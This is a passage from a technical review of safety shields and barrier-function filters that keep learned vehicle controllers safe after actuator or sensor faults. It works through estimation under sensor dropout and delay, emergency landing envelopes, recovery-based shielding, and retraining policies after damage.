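| Any number, with a stored forward set | Limits on a small loss of control and a small change in dynamics | Well under a second | Correct the stored set as El-Kebir and colleagues do, then check a plan that ends in a safe condition |
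| No more than the number of independent controls | Only the present response and how quickly it can change | Depends on the solver | Use Ornik's guaranteed set to choose a destination, and check the path separately |
| Up to 4 | A new model that changes a small part of the safe set | A few seconds | HJ-Patch |
| Up to 4 | A new model that changes the whole safe set | Several seconds or more | SafeAdapt-refineCBF on a graphics processor |
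| About 2 | An unexplained force that varies smoothly with the state | Time to collect data, plus about 2 s | Learn a disturbance bound and recompute, as Fisac and colleagues do |
| Any number, in a linear model | Constant actuator effectiveness within known limits, with force to spare | No time to recompute | The reference-model filter of Autenrieb and colleagues |
| More than 4, with no suitable stored set | No useful limits | Any | None of these methods gives a guarantee, so the vehicle needs a recovery controller |

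## Keeping the shield sound when sensors fail

A correct safe set gives no protection if the shield looks up the wrong state in it, as in the earlier example of a range sensor that reads 5 m too long. At 20 m/s, the car needs about 2.5 m more room for every extra 1 m/s, so a speedometer that reads 2 m/s too low has about the same effect as that range error. To allow for such errors, a shield can use the set of all states the vehicle could be in instead of a single estimated state.

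### Tracking the possible states

The shield updates this set *X* at every control step:

*X*(*k*+1) = { *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) : *x* in *X*(*k*), *w* in *W* } ∩ { states that could have produced the new measurement }.

The first part predicts where each possible state could lead under the command *u* and any modelled disturbance *w*. The intersection then removes the states that the new measurement rules out.

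Suppose the car measures its gap as 40 m, to within 1 m, and its speed as 20 m/s, to within 0.5 m/s. After it holds its speed for half a second, the gap must be between 28.75 and 31.25 m. A new reading of 30.5 m, also accurate to within 1 m, puts the gap between 29.5 and 31.5 m, so the true gap lies in the overlap, between 29.5 and 31.25 m. The true state stays in the set computed this way if the errors and disturbances stay within their assumed bounds. The zonotopes used for forward reachability can also store these sets.

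The shield may accept an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. For the braking car, full braking is the best response in every state, so the shield only has to test the shortest possible gap together with the highest possible speed.

### One action for every possible state

Steering is harder, because there may be no single action that is safe in every possible state. This was the problem with the uncertain steering fault earlier, where the car was too close to stop and could move only 2 m sideways in the one second it had left. Suppose the steering now works in both directions but the car's position is uncertain, and the car must pass at least 2 m from the obstacle's centre line.

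If the car starts 0.5 m left of the centre line, it can pass on the left, but swerving right takes it only 1.5 m past the line, so it crashes. If it starts 0.5 m right of the line, only the right swerve works. When the shield's estimate places the car only within 0.5 m of the centre line, no single action is safe for every possible position, even though each position has a safe action.

The car can avoid this by committing to one side earlier. To be sure of passing on the left, it must move 2.5 m, which takes 1.12 s, so it needs a gap of 22.4 m.

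An action may be safe for every state the vehicle could be in now, yet lead to a set of possible states for which no single action is safe at the next step. The full rule is therefore recursive. After an allowed action, every set of possible states that could result from the next measurement must also have an allowed action.

### Shielding under partial observability

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) applies this rule to learning agents that observe only part of the state. Computing the shield requires the possible transitions and observations, but not their probabilities. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still avoid failure and eventually reach its goal from every set of possible states that could follow.

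In six grid-world tasks, an unshielded agent violated the safety requirement in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while the shielded agent never did. Giving an agent the set of possible states as an extra input helped it learn but did not keep it safe, because the set describes where the agent might be, not what an action will lead to.

The agent can also act to shrink the set. In one task, it had to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot that it could see only at close range. When the shield ruled out two directions, the agent used its turn to scan the whole grid. A vehicle could similarly slow down to take more measurements before it passes an obstacle.

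The number of possible sets grows exponentially, since *n* states have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore splits the model into regions and computes a shield for each. The agent may take only actions that all the regional shields allow. For a maze with 101 states, this cut the computation time from 598 s to 55 s. With 401 states, computing a single shield timed out, while computing the regional shields took 27 minutes.

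Their theorem for avoiding failure guarantees that no allowed action enters a failure state, but not that an allowed action always exists. Each regional shield treats the states just across its border as the end of the run and counts them as safe unless they are failures themselves. In the toy car model used earlier, a car at gap 3 and speed 3 can brake to gap 1 and speed 2, where a crash is unavoidable. If the border lies between gaps 2 and 1, the first shield allows this move, and the second shield then has no allowed action. A designer could fix this by marking border states with no allowed action as failures and recomputing the shields until nothing changes.

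Both studies used policies trained by reinforcement learning, but only in grid worlds, and no sensor failed partway through a run. There is little evidence that these shields work with learned policies on real vehicles.

### Dropout, delay, noise and bias

A dropout removes the intersection from the update, so the set can only follow the prediction. Suppose the range sensor stops working while the car holds an estimated 20 m/s. Its speed error is at most 0.5 m/s, and its range error is 1 m at the start. In the worst case, the car is travelling at 20.5 m/s and the obstacle is 1 m closer than estimated. The estimated gap must then be at least

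20.5²/16 + 1 ≈ 27.3 m.

Without range data, the car has to work out the gap from its speed, and the range error grows by up to 0.5 m every second. After 4 s it has reached 3 m, and the estimated gap must be at least

20.5²/16 + 3 ≈ 29.3 m.

The requirement has risen by only 2 m, but the car has covered an estimated 80 m. The car can hold its speed for the full 4 s only if the estimated gap was at least 109.3 m when the sensor failed. If that gap was 100 m, the car must brake after about 3.5 s.

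This calculation assumes a stationary obstacle that the sensor had already detected. A pedestrian walking towards the car at 2 m/s could come 8 m closer during the dropout and another 5 m while the car brakes. Without range data, the car cannot detect new obstacles, so it must be able to stop within a stretch of road that it had already found clear and that nothing could have entered since.

Other range-sensor faults change the requirement as follows:

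| Fault | Change to the set of possible states | Estimated gap needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | Range error of 1 m | 27.3 m |
| Noise doubles | Range error of 2 m | 28.3 m |
| Unknown constant bias of up to 3 m | Range error of 4 m | 30.3 m |
| Readings arrive 0.5 s late | Prediction over 0.5 s, range error of 1.25 m | 27.5 m |
| No readings for 4 s | Prediction over 4 s, range error of 3 m | 29.3 m |

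The shield must treat random noise and constant bias differently, even if their bounds are equal. When noise varies from reading to reading, the shield can narrow the set of possible states by intersecting the sets that each reading allows. A constant bias shifts every reading by the same amount, so the shield must keep the full allowance for it until another sensor provides a check.

When sensor readings arrive late, the shield must predict the present state from an old measurement. If a vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, a reading that is half a second old puts the obstacle 10 m too far away. The shield in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) starts from the last known state and finds every state the vehicle could have reached under the commands issued since then. It accepts a new action only if that action is safe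 from all of these states.

The researchers tested the shield with input delays of up to 1.5 s in CARLA, a driving simulator. Longer delays made the shield brake earlier, and the car avoided collisions in every crossing scenario tested. In the pedestrian scenarios, the shield occasionally had no allowed action because the model was too coarse, but the car never violated the safety requirement. Computing the shield for the crossing took 13 s for a delay of 0.5 s and 167 s for 1.5 s, so it must be computed before a fault occurs. CARLA's standard driving program, modified to be more reckless, controlled the car, so the tests do not show how a learned policy would behave with delayed inputs.

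### Using the remaining sensors

Other sensors can limit how much the set grows. If the speed sensor fails but the range sensor works, two range readings taken 4 s apart, each accurate to 1 m, give the average speed to within 0.5 m/s. The present speed is less certain because the car may have accelerated between readings. If both sensors fail for 4 s and the car knows its acceleration only to within 0.5 m/s², the speed error grows to 2.5 m/s and the range error to 7 m. The required gap is then 38.6 m.

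When sensors disagree, the shield must select which readings to use. Suppose three sensors place an obstacle at 39–41 m, 39–43 m and 45.5–46.5 m. No distance fits all three, so at least one sensor is wrong. If at most one can be wrong, the true distance must lie in at least two of the intervals, which leaves 39–41 m. With only the first and third sensors, the shield could not identify the faulty one, so it would have to keep both intervals and brake for the nearer one.

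A faulty reading can also corrupt the set before the shield detects the fault. If the sensor overestimates the range, intersecting the set with that reading may remove the true state, and later predictions then start from the wrong set. To recover, the shield needs a stored set from before the fault could have begun. It can run that set forward through the recorded commands, as it would for delayed data, without the suspect readings. If the detector always finds a fault within one second, the range error after this correction is 1.5 m in the example.

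A slow drift may go undetected for much longer. As with small brake faults, the shield must always allow for the largest drift the detector could miss.

### Barrier conditions with an uncertain state

In a barrier condition, an error in the state changes both the safety margin and the effect of the controls. In continuous time, the condition for a margin *h* has the form

*a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*)*u* ≥ 0.

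Here *a* contains the change in the margin without control plus the permitted rate of loss, and *b* describes the effect of the control.

Suppose the car estimates a gap *d* of 35 m and a speed *v* of 20 m/s, with errors of up to 1 m and 0.5 m/s. The margin is *h* = *d* − *v*²/16, and it may shrink by at most *h* per second. This requires *a* + *bu* ≥ 0, where *u* is the braking deceleration. At the estimate, *a* is −10 and *b* is 2.5, so the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more. In the worst state within the error bounds, *a* is −12.77 and *b* is 2.56, so the car must brake at 4.98 m/s² or more.

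Set-based filters require the condition to hold at every possible state, which gives 4.98 m/s² here. Point-based filters evaluate it at the estimated state and subtract a margin for estimation error. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced a point-based condition for systems that estimate their state with a learned perception module. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) combined this condition with a way of building control invariant sets and tested the result on a Segway with a stereo camera.

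A barrier function that works with exact measurements may have no valid measurement-robust version, especially when the errors are large. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proposes another robust condition. Rober, Jia and How (2026) note in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that such a condition can always be formed from an existing barrier function. However, its two tuning parameters do not adapt to the size of the error, so it can allow safety violations.

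Rober and colleagues find that point-based filters tend to allow collisions as the error grows, while set-based filters become too cautious when the vehicle could pass an obstacle on either side. GUARDIAN, a set-based method that uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, is also limited to a single control input.

Their own filter, the DMR-CBF, combines the two approaches. It uses the worst value of *a* over the whole set but takes *b* from the estimate:

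min over *x* in *X* of *a*(*x*) + *b*(*x̂*)*u* ≥ 0,

where *x̂* is the estimated state. In the car example, this requires braking at 5.11 m/s². Near an obstacle, it lets the vehicle commit to the side that the estimate favours. The drawback is that *b* may have the opposite sign at the true state, in which case the command steers the vehicle towards the obstacle.

Rober and colleagues test whether an action is safe despite this error by checking that the left side of the inequality is at least *G*. Here *G* is the most the control's benefit could drop if the vehicle is in another possible state instead of the estimated one. But when the filter corrects an action, it makes the smallest correction, which leaves the left side at exactly zero. The corrected action therefore passes only if *G* is also zero.

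Braking at 5.11 m/s² is safe for the car in every possible state but fails the test, because *G* is 0.32. Braking at 5.24 m/s² would pass. A designer who wants the guarantee could therefore include *G* in the constraint, although this would bring back some of the caution that the method is meant to avoid.

Rober and colleagues also trained a network to replace the worst-case calculation. A four-legged robot using the network crossed an obstacle field even though its position estimate drifted, whereas it hit an obstacle when using a standard barrier filter. The learned version has no safety guarantee. Its training simulated constant estimation errors within a chosen range, so it did not cover a sensor error that suddenly jumps beyond that range.

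### When perception fails

A camera-based system needs a perception network to estimate the state from images, and the network's errors usually have no hard bound. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction to obtain a probabilistic bound. They measure the network's errors on labelled images not used in training, then make the network return a set of states large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability. Their shield permits an action only if it is allowed for every state in the set.

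A simulation tested the shield on an aircraft taxiing task, with a small wheeled robot standing in for the aircraft. The model had 15 states, each a combination of position and heading, and the aircraft could steer left, steer right or go straight. Every state had at least one allowed action, but some sets of possible states had no action that was allowed in all of them, which left the aircraft stuck. Failure was generally less likely with this shield than with one that assumed perfect perception. Raising the probability that the set contained the true state from 95% to 99% or more made the sets larger, and the aircraft often got stuck.

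Some of the reduction in failures came from runs that ended early because the aircraft was stuck. Stopping is reasonable on a taxiway, but an aircraft in flight would need a backup controller. The tests used fixed rules to choose among the allowed actions, so only the perception was learned.

The guarantee for perception applies to new images from the same distribution as the calibration images. The shield changes where the aircraft goes and therefore what its camera records, so Scarbro and colleagues leave a safety guarantee for the complete system to future work. A sensor fault also changes the images, so calibration with a clean lens does not bound the errors made with a dirty one.

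### Latent safety filters and unfamiliar observations

Latent safety filters avoid estimating a physical state. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), an encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent state. A world model, a network that predicts future latent states, simulates the effect of each action. A classifier labels failures, and reinforcement learning approximates the reachability value function in the latent space.

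The method can handle failures that are hard to describe with equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy learned from demonstrations. As Nakamura and colleagues point out, even an exact solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. If those data lack examples of a certain failure, the model may predict a safe outcome for an action that causes it.

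Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, address this with UNISafe, which also avoids predictions that the world model cannot make reliably. Several networks predict the next latent state, and their disagreement *u* measures how unfamiliar the situation is. The safety margin becomes

min{ ℓ(*z*), κ(ε − *u*) },

where ℓ(*z*) is the margin to known failures, ε is the largest acceptable disagreement and κ sets the relative scale. The filter thus treats unfamiliar situations as failures and steers away from them in advance.

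In a simulated task, a policy trained with reinforcement learning controlled a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack. The policy alone failed in 41% of 1,000 runs. A latent filter without the disagreement term reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%, although the share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. UNISafe also reduced failures when a real arm replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a block tower. These tests support using UNISafe with learned policies on robot arms but provide little evidence about fast vehicles.

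Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction on familiar data. This limits how often the filter treats familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. In a simulated car test whose training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, it recognised only 43%. The model can also mispredict familiar situations, so they are not always safe.

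The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear during operation. A camera failure while the vehicle is moving breaks the second assumption. The encoder may map the damaged image to a familiar latent state, so the filter may not detect the fault. If the filter does detect it, every action may look unfamiliar, because no movement of the vehicle repairs the camera. The vehicle then needs a backup controller that does not use the camera, such as one that brakes based on the set of possible states estimated from its other sensors.

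## Recovering the vehicle and retraining its policy

By the time a correct safe set for the damaged vehicle is available, the vehicle may already be outside it. If the braking car loses half its braking force at 20 m/s with 40 m left, it needs 50 m to stop, so braking can no longer prevent a collision. The shield then cannot guarantee safety, and its usual test rejects every action. It needs a different objective, such as delaying the failure, reducing the harm, or reaching a state from which an emergency stop or landing is possible. If the vehicle survives, its policy also has to change, because the policy learned to control an undamaged vehicle.

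### Control outside the safe set

The car should still brake as hard as it can. Under constant braking *a*, it reaches the obstacle at a speed of

√(*v*² − 2*ad*) = √(−2*aV*),

so the value function still measures how bad the outcome will be after it has turned negative. At 40 m with half the braking force, *V* is −10 m and the car hits the obstacle at about 8.9 m/s. If it first holds its speed for 0.5 s, *V* falls to −20 m and the impact speed rises to 12.6 m/s, which doubles the energy of the collision. A shield that has lost its guarantee should therefore act at once on its present estimate of the fault instead of waiting for a better one.

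Braking also delays the collision from 2 s to about 2.8 s, which helps only if something might change in that time. For example, the obstacle might move, or the fault might clear, as it did for the simulated evader that regained its ability to turn.

For some vehicles these aims conflict. An aircraft without engine power stays up longest at one speed but glides furthest at a higher one. Suppose it sinks at 4 m/s when flying at 50 m/s and at 4.6 m/s when flying at 66 m/s. From a height of 600 m, the slower glide lasts 150 s and covers 7.5 km, while the faster one lasts 130 s and covers 8.6 km. If the runway is 8 km away, a controller that delays the landing as long as possible will miss it.

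The value function can also rank harms badly, because its margin is usually a distance. If the margin is the smaller of the distances to a pedestrian and to the edge of the road, running 1 m off the road scores the same as overlapping the pedestrian by 1 m. To reduce harm, a designer has to replace the distance inside the failure set with a measure of harm, such as impact energy weighted much more heavily for people. Minimising that measure is an ordinary optimal control problem. The solution doesn't guarantee safety, but engineers can compute it in advance for the most likely faults.

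Before the shield treats a crash as unavoidable, it should check whether its model leaves out a way of avoiding it. Adding 1 m/s² of engine braking to the weakened brakes would shorten the car's stopping distance to exactly 40 m. The steering may also still work. If it does and the next lane is free, the car can swerve around the obstacle, which takes only 20 m of road in the earlier steering example.

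### Emergency landing envelopes

An aircraft without thrust has no control invariant set in the air, because no control can keep it flying forever. Its safety therefore depends on whether it can reach the ground gently. The states from which it can land gently form a reach-avoid set. From each of these states, some control brings the vehicle to a target within a given time, without entering the failure set on the way, under every modelled disturbance.

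The backward recursion needs one extra function, *g*(*x*), which is positive inside the target and negative outside:

*V*(*x*, *N*) = min{ ℓ(*x*), *g*(*x*) }

*V*(*x*, *k*) = min{ ℓ(*x*), max{ *g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *w* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*), *k* + 1) } }

The maximum with *g* lets the vehicle finish as soon as it reaches the target, but the minimum with ℓ requires every state up to then to be failure-free.

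In *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications*, Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) argue that a single failure set is too crude for an emergency. An aircraft's normal speed limits include a margin that protects it from stalling and structural wear. An aircraft that is never allowed to use that margin may be unable to land. They therefore divide the states into a nominal region, a degraded region that the aircraft may use for a limited time, and a critical region that it must never enter.

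A landing accumulates cost at a rate of *c*(*x*) per second in the degraded region, and the total must stay within a budget *Q*. To compute the reach-avoid set, Mballo and colleagues add the remaining budget *z* as a state variable with *z*′ = −*c*(*x*). The touchdown conditions can then include a non-negative *z*. If the set is computed on a grid, the new variable adds one dimension.

Their example is a fixed-wing aircraft that loses its thrust at a height of up to 36 m. The model has three state variables, namely airspeed, flight-path angle and height, and the only control is the angle of attack. Airspeeds from 66 to 79 m/s are nominal, and the hard limits are 61 and 84 m/s. The aircraft must touch down at a nominal airspeed while descending at no more than 0.91 m/s. If its airspeed is *e* outside the nominal range, the cost per second is

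*c* = 1 − exp(−*Ke*/5),

where 5 m/s is the width of the degraded band on each side and *K* sets how strict the cost is. At 2.5 m/s above the nominal range, the cost is 0.39 per second for *K* = 1 and 0.99 for *K* = 10. A budget of 5 would therefore last 12.7 s at that speed under the first setting and 5.0 s under the second.

With that budget, every state at a height of 30 m from which the aircraft could still land safely was in the degraded region, at all three levels of strictness the researchers used. A calculation that treated the nominal limits as hard would have found no safe landing from that height. A likely reason is that an aircraft without thrust has to start fast to have enough airspeed left at touchdown.

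Mballo and colleagues also prove that a stricter cost can only shrink the envelope, so a bisection search can find the mildest cost that meets a given requirement. When they required the envelope to cover at most 35% of the degraded region, the greatest height from which a landing was guaranteed was 33.5 m. This requirement limits the volume of a region of states, which is a poor indicator of the wear any one landing causes. They suggest measures based on the worst landing path as future work.

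The model does not include horizontal position, so it cannot account for whether there is a runway below. A 3° descent from 36 m covers about 700 m of ground. The results are numerical and assume that the damaged aircraft's dynamics are known from the moment of failure. The study has no learned policy, but a shield could use the same method after a fault. For example, it might let a drone's remaining motors run above their rated power for ten seconds while keeping the distance to people as a hard limit.

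### Recovery-based shielding

A vehicle may still be able to reach safety after a fault although its new dynamics are uncertain. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, presents a shield for uncertain dynamics that does not need the whole safe set. It needs a small control invariant set around a steady condition and a simple backup controller that keeps the vehicle there. "Recovery" means returning to this set. At each control step, the shield

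1. predicts the state after the policy's proposed action,
2. predicts the following steps under the backup controller, up to a chosen horizon,
3. accepts the action if the predicted states avoid failure and end in the invariant set, and
4. otherwise hands control to the backup controller.

For the car, the backup controller is full braking, and the invariant set contains the states in which the car is stopped short of the obstacle. The check resembles the stored stopping plans described earlier, except that the model is a Gaussian process learned from data. It predicts how the state changes in one step, giving a mean and a covariance. The shield propagates these through all the steps to get an ellipsoid of likely states at each step, then tests the ellipsoids.

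Because the model is statistical, the guarantee is a probability. Each step *t* has a risk tolerance ε_t, and the probability of a failure during the run is at most the sum of these tolerances. A run of 1,000 steps with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ each has a total risk of at most 10%. For an endless run, the tolerances have to shrink so that their sum stays finite. Goodall suggests ε_t = ε/(π²(*t* + 1)²), where ε is the limit on the total risk. If ε is 1%, the tolerance falls to about 10⁻⁹ after 1,000 steps, or 100 s at ten steps per second. Such a small probability depends on the extreme tails of the predicted distribution, which flight data can hardly confirm.

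The safety theorem also relies on these assumptions:

- The designer has a backup controller and an invariant set that hold under every disturbance and sensor error.
- The vehicle starts inside that set.
- The Gaussian process states its own uncertainty correctly, with high probability.
- The predicted states follow a nearly Gaussian distribution.

A fault can violate the theorem's first three conditions at once. Engineers computed the backup controller and its safe set for the healthy vehicle, the damaged vehicle may be outside its new safe set, and the Gaussian process learned from data on the healthy vehicle. The vehicle would need a stored backup controller for the fault and new data before the theorem could apply again.

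Even without a fault, the published formulas appear too optimistic in two respects. First, they size each ellipsoid with the formula for a single normal variable, which gives 3.72 standard deviations for a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. With four state variables, an ellipsoid of that size misses the true state 0.8% of the time, about 80 times the tolerance. Second, 3.72 is correct for a single flat limit such as a wall, but the shield checks several limits over many steps, and the risks add up.

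The prediction also assumes that the model's errors are independent at each step, so they partly cancel. But a weak brake causes the same error at every step. Suppose the shield estimates the car's braking as 4 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². If the error changed independently every 0.1 s, the stopping distance from 20 m/s would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 m, and the shield would require a gap of 50.8 m. If the error is constant, the standard deviation is about 1.25 m, and the shield should require 55.1 m. A car that can brake at only 3.8 m/s² needs 52.6 m to stop, so it would crash with a gap of 50.8 m.

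Goodall tested the shield in ten simulated control tasks, none involving a vehicle fault, with five training runs for each. By the end of training, the shielded agents were no longer committing safety violations in any task. In seven tasks, they also earned or tied for the highest return among the methods without violations. Some violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data, and a newly damaged vehicle would have much the same lack of data.

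*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) learns the backup policy instead of requiring one in advance. It trains the policy to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, giving late failures the same weight as early ones, which avoids the optimism of the discounted recursions described earlier. The shield allows an action if switching to the backup policy afterwards would keep the probability of failure below the tolerance for that step.

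RECREG has three modes. If the designer knows the exact transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the start of training. If the agent estimates them from data, the guarantee is statistical. Without a model, the agent learns the failure probabilities directly, and its estimates are guaranteed only to converge. These guarantees apply mainly to systems with finitely many states. After a fault, the first mode would need an accurate stored model of the damage, while the other two need experience with the damaged vehicle, which the agent does not yet have.

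### Keeping the old policy or switching to another

The quickest option is to keep the healthy vehicle's policy under the new shield. Goodall's safety proof makes no assumption about the policy, and neither do the reachability shields in the previous sections, so safety does not require a new one. However, the vehicle may do little useful work with the old policy.

Suppose the car's policy learned to begin braking when the gap falls to 1.2 times the healthy stopping distance, or 30 m at 20 m/s. The healthy shield never has to intervene. After the brakes lose half their force, the new shield starts full braking at 50 m. The gap then stays at twice the healthy stopping distance as the car slows, so the policy never proposes to brake. The shield overrides it at all 50 control steps until the car stops.

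One of Goodall's tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. It earns rewards for staying upright and for moving forward. The shield kept it upright for all 1,000 steps but intervened at every one. The robot collected exactly the 1,000 points for staying upright and made no forward progress. Goodall attributes this to the backup controller and the small invariant set. If a shield intervenes at a similar rate on a damaged vehicle, the backup controller is really in control, and the vehicle should use it to stop or land instead of continuing its task.

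Engineers can also train a policy for each likely fault and let the vehicle switch to the matching one when a fault occurs. The vehicle should load the new shield and backup controller before switching, since they protect it whichever policy is active. It also needs a rule to prevent rapid switching. Two policies that each stabilise a vehicle can destabilise it when they alternate quickly, because each may reverse a correction the other has begun. The vehicle could switch to a policy for worse damage immediately, but return to one for milder damage only after the estimated severity of the fault has stayed low for a few seconds.

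Habib, Maqsood and ud Din (2025), in *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for one fault, the loss of a propeller. The controllers must hold a simulated quadcopter at its starting height of 100 m with three rotors, but may let its heading and horizontal position drift. They compared DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains neural networks for continuous controls, with a dynamic programming method that uses a model to evaluate the possible rotor speeds at each step.

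The dynamic programming method switches between two rewards. While the quadcopter rotates at less than 10 rad/s (about 1.6 revolutions per second), the method rewards the controller for holding height. Above that rate, it rewards the controller only for slowing the rotation. The controller then briefly shuts down two rotors and runs the third at full speed, which makes the quadcopter lose some height. Habib and colleagues report a 3,000 s (50-minute) hover in their results but "up to 10 minutes" in their conclusion.

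The DDPG controller kept the quadcopter hovering for about 170 s, but training episodes were the same length, so this does not show how long it could have continued. The simulation ignored aerodynamic forces on the body. In five tests with different starting speeds or tilts, the quadcopter stayed between 90 and 102 m. It lost the most height when it started with a downward speed of 5 m/s. A 10 m drop that is harmless from 100 m would cause a crash from 5 m, and these controllers have no shield that accounts for altitude.

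### Giving the policy an estimate of the fault

A single policy can cover many faults if it receives information about the damage as an input. Kim and colleagues train their quadrotor policy in two stages. In the first, a network compresses the simulated drone's true physical parameters into a short list of numbers for the policy. A real drone cannot measure these parameters, so in the second stage another network learns to reproduce the list from the last second of states and commands. In flight, this second network updates the list while the policy's weights stay fixed.

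A conventional controller flies the drone, and the policy adds a correction of at most 20% to its commands. This cap limits the harm a bad correction can do, but it isn't a shield, because the system never checks whether the resulting state is safe. The cap also limits how well the policy can compensate for a fault. In the worst fault tested, a motor turned at 80% of its commanded speed. Raising the command by 20% brings the motor to 96% of the speed originally commanded but only 92% of the thrust, because thrust grows with the square of the speed.

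The 95% success rate mentioned earlier also depends on a lenient definition. A flight would count as a success if the drone stayed within 0.173 m of its target for at least one second, even if it later crashed. The conventional controller alone succeeded in 53% of flights by this measure, although its average position error was 1.22 m, compared with 0.129 m for the full system. The adaptation did carry over to a heavier and a lighter drone not used in training, with success rates of 91% and 96%.

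A sudden fault is a problem for this design because the recorded history mixes healthy and damaged behaviour for the next second. After 0.3 s, about 70% of the history still dates from before the fault. The vehicle could clear the history when its fault detector raises an alarm, but the network would then have a much shorter record to work with.

Wafi instead uses the observer described earlier to estimate the actuator and sensor faults explicitly, and passes the estimates to a control system built around DDPG. In simulations of three fault scenarios, Wafi compares how closely the drone follows its path with and without compensation. The design contains no shield. A shield could use the same estimates, but it would need the whole range of possible faults, while a policy can often work with the best guess.

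### Continuing to train after the fault

When no stored policy suits the damage, the vehicle has to learn from new experience, and records from before the fault can bias what it learns. Suppose a car fits a braking model to equal numbers of records from before and after the fault. Full braking slowed the car at 8 m/s² before the fault and 4 m/s² after it, so the model predicts 6 m/s². From 20 m/s, the predicted stopping distance is 33 m, but the damaged car needs 50 m.

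After a fault, stale data can remain in the dynamics model, the replay buffer that stores past experience, and the network that estimates returns. Deleting all of it is safe but wasteful, because a brake fault does not invalidate what the car has learned about its steering. If each record includes the fault parameter, a policy that takes this parameter as an input can still learn from the old records.

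Old records can also provide realistic starting points for simulation. Goodall's agent draws a past state from its buffer and trains on a short run simulated from that state with its Gaussian process. After a fault, the vehicle could keep the recorded states, discard the outcomes that followed and simulate new ones with a model of the damage. States outside the new safe set are less useful as starting points, unless the policy is meant to learn how to act there.

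Learning a complete policy in flight would take too long. Habib and colleagues needed more than 130,000 episodes to train their DDPG controller. At the maximum length of 170 s each, that would be about 256 days of flying, and many early episodes presumably ended in crashes. A damaged vehicle can therefore adjust only a small part of its policy while it is moving, and engineers have to retrain the rest in simulation.

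Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, takes this approach for a simulated Cessna Citation II. The main policy is trained in advance on a healthy aircraft and then frozen. A single trainable layer turns its output into the final command:

*u* = tanh(*W* π(*s*)),

where π(*s*) is the output of the frozen policy and *W* contains the weights that change in flight. For small commands, doubling a weight roughly makes up for a control surface that has lost half its effect. No weight can compensate for a surface that is stuck.

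To adjust *W*, the controller estimates how small changes in its commands affect the aircraft. It updates this local model 100 times a second and gives older measurements less weight. If the weight falls by 1% per step, a measurement that is one second old still counts for 37%. When the prediction error passes a threshold, the controller resets its confidence in the model so that new data can change the model quickly. The local model describes only the present flight condition, so it would not be enough to compute a new safe set.

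The thesis compares three frozen policies, trained with SAC, DSAC and RUN-DSAC, with and without the adaptive layer. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. DSAC also learns the spread of possible returns, and RUN-DSAC uses that spread when choosing actions. The table shows the average error in pitch, roll and sideslip over 30 s flights, as a normalised percentage.

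| Policy | No fault | Elevator limited to ±2.5° | Rudder stuck at −15° |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, frozen | 6.3% | 8.6% | 71.8% |
| SAC, adaptive | 2.2% | 6.8% | 35.7% |
| DSAC, frozen | 9.4% | 10.9% | 299.6% |
| DSAC, adaptive | 4.0% | 7.3% | 24.7% |
| RUN-DSAC, frozen | 8.3% | 9.7% | 67.1% |
| RUN-DSAC, adaptive | 2.6% | 6.0% | 28.7% |

Adaptation reduced the error in every case, even without a fault, so part of the benefit comes from generally better tracking and not from fault tolerance. With the stuck rudder, the adaptive policies regained much of their control of pitch and roll, but their sideslip error stayed between 63% and 65%. Of the three adaptive policies, DSAC was the worst without a fault and the best with the stuck rudder, so performance on a healthy aircraft is a poor guide to how well a policy will adapt.

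The frozen policy also matters, because the online learning method could not stabilise the aircraft alone, even without a fault. Each test used eight random seeds. The thesis separately reports runs in which the aircraft diverged, so the average errors don't show how often the aircraft would have been lost.

An earlier study of fixed-wing flight, *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Gavra and van Kampen, 2024), combined deep reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search over a population of policies. The resulting controllers tracked the commanded attitude better than a deep reinforcement learning baseline in nine of ten cases and moved the controls more smoothly.

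The fault experiments on quadrotors and the Citation show good average performance in simulation, but none uses a shield that bounds the risk of a crash. The two recovery-based methods have shields with probability guarantees that depend on their assumptions, but these methods are designed for unknown dynamics in general rather than for a sudden fault.

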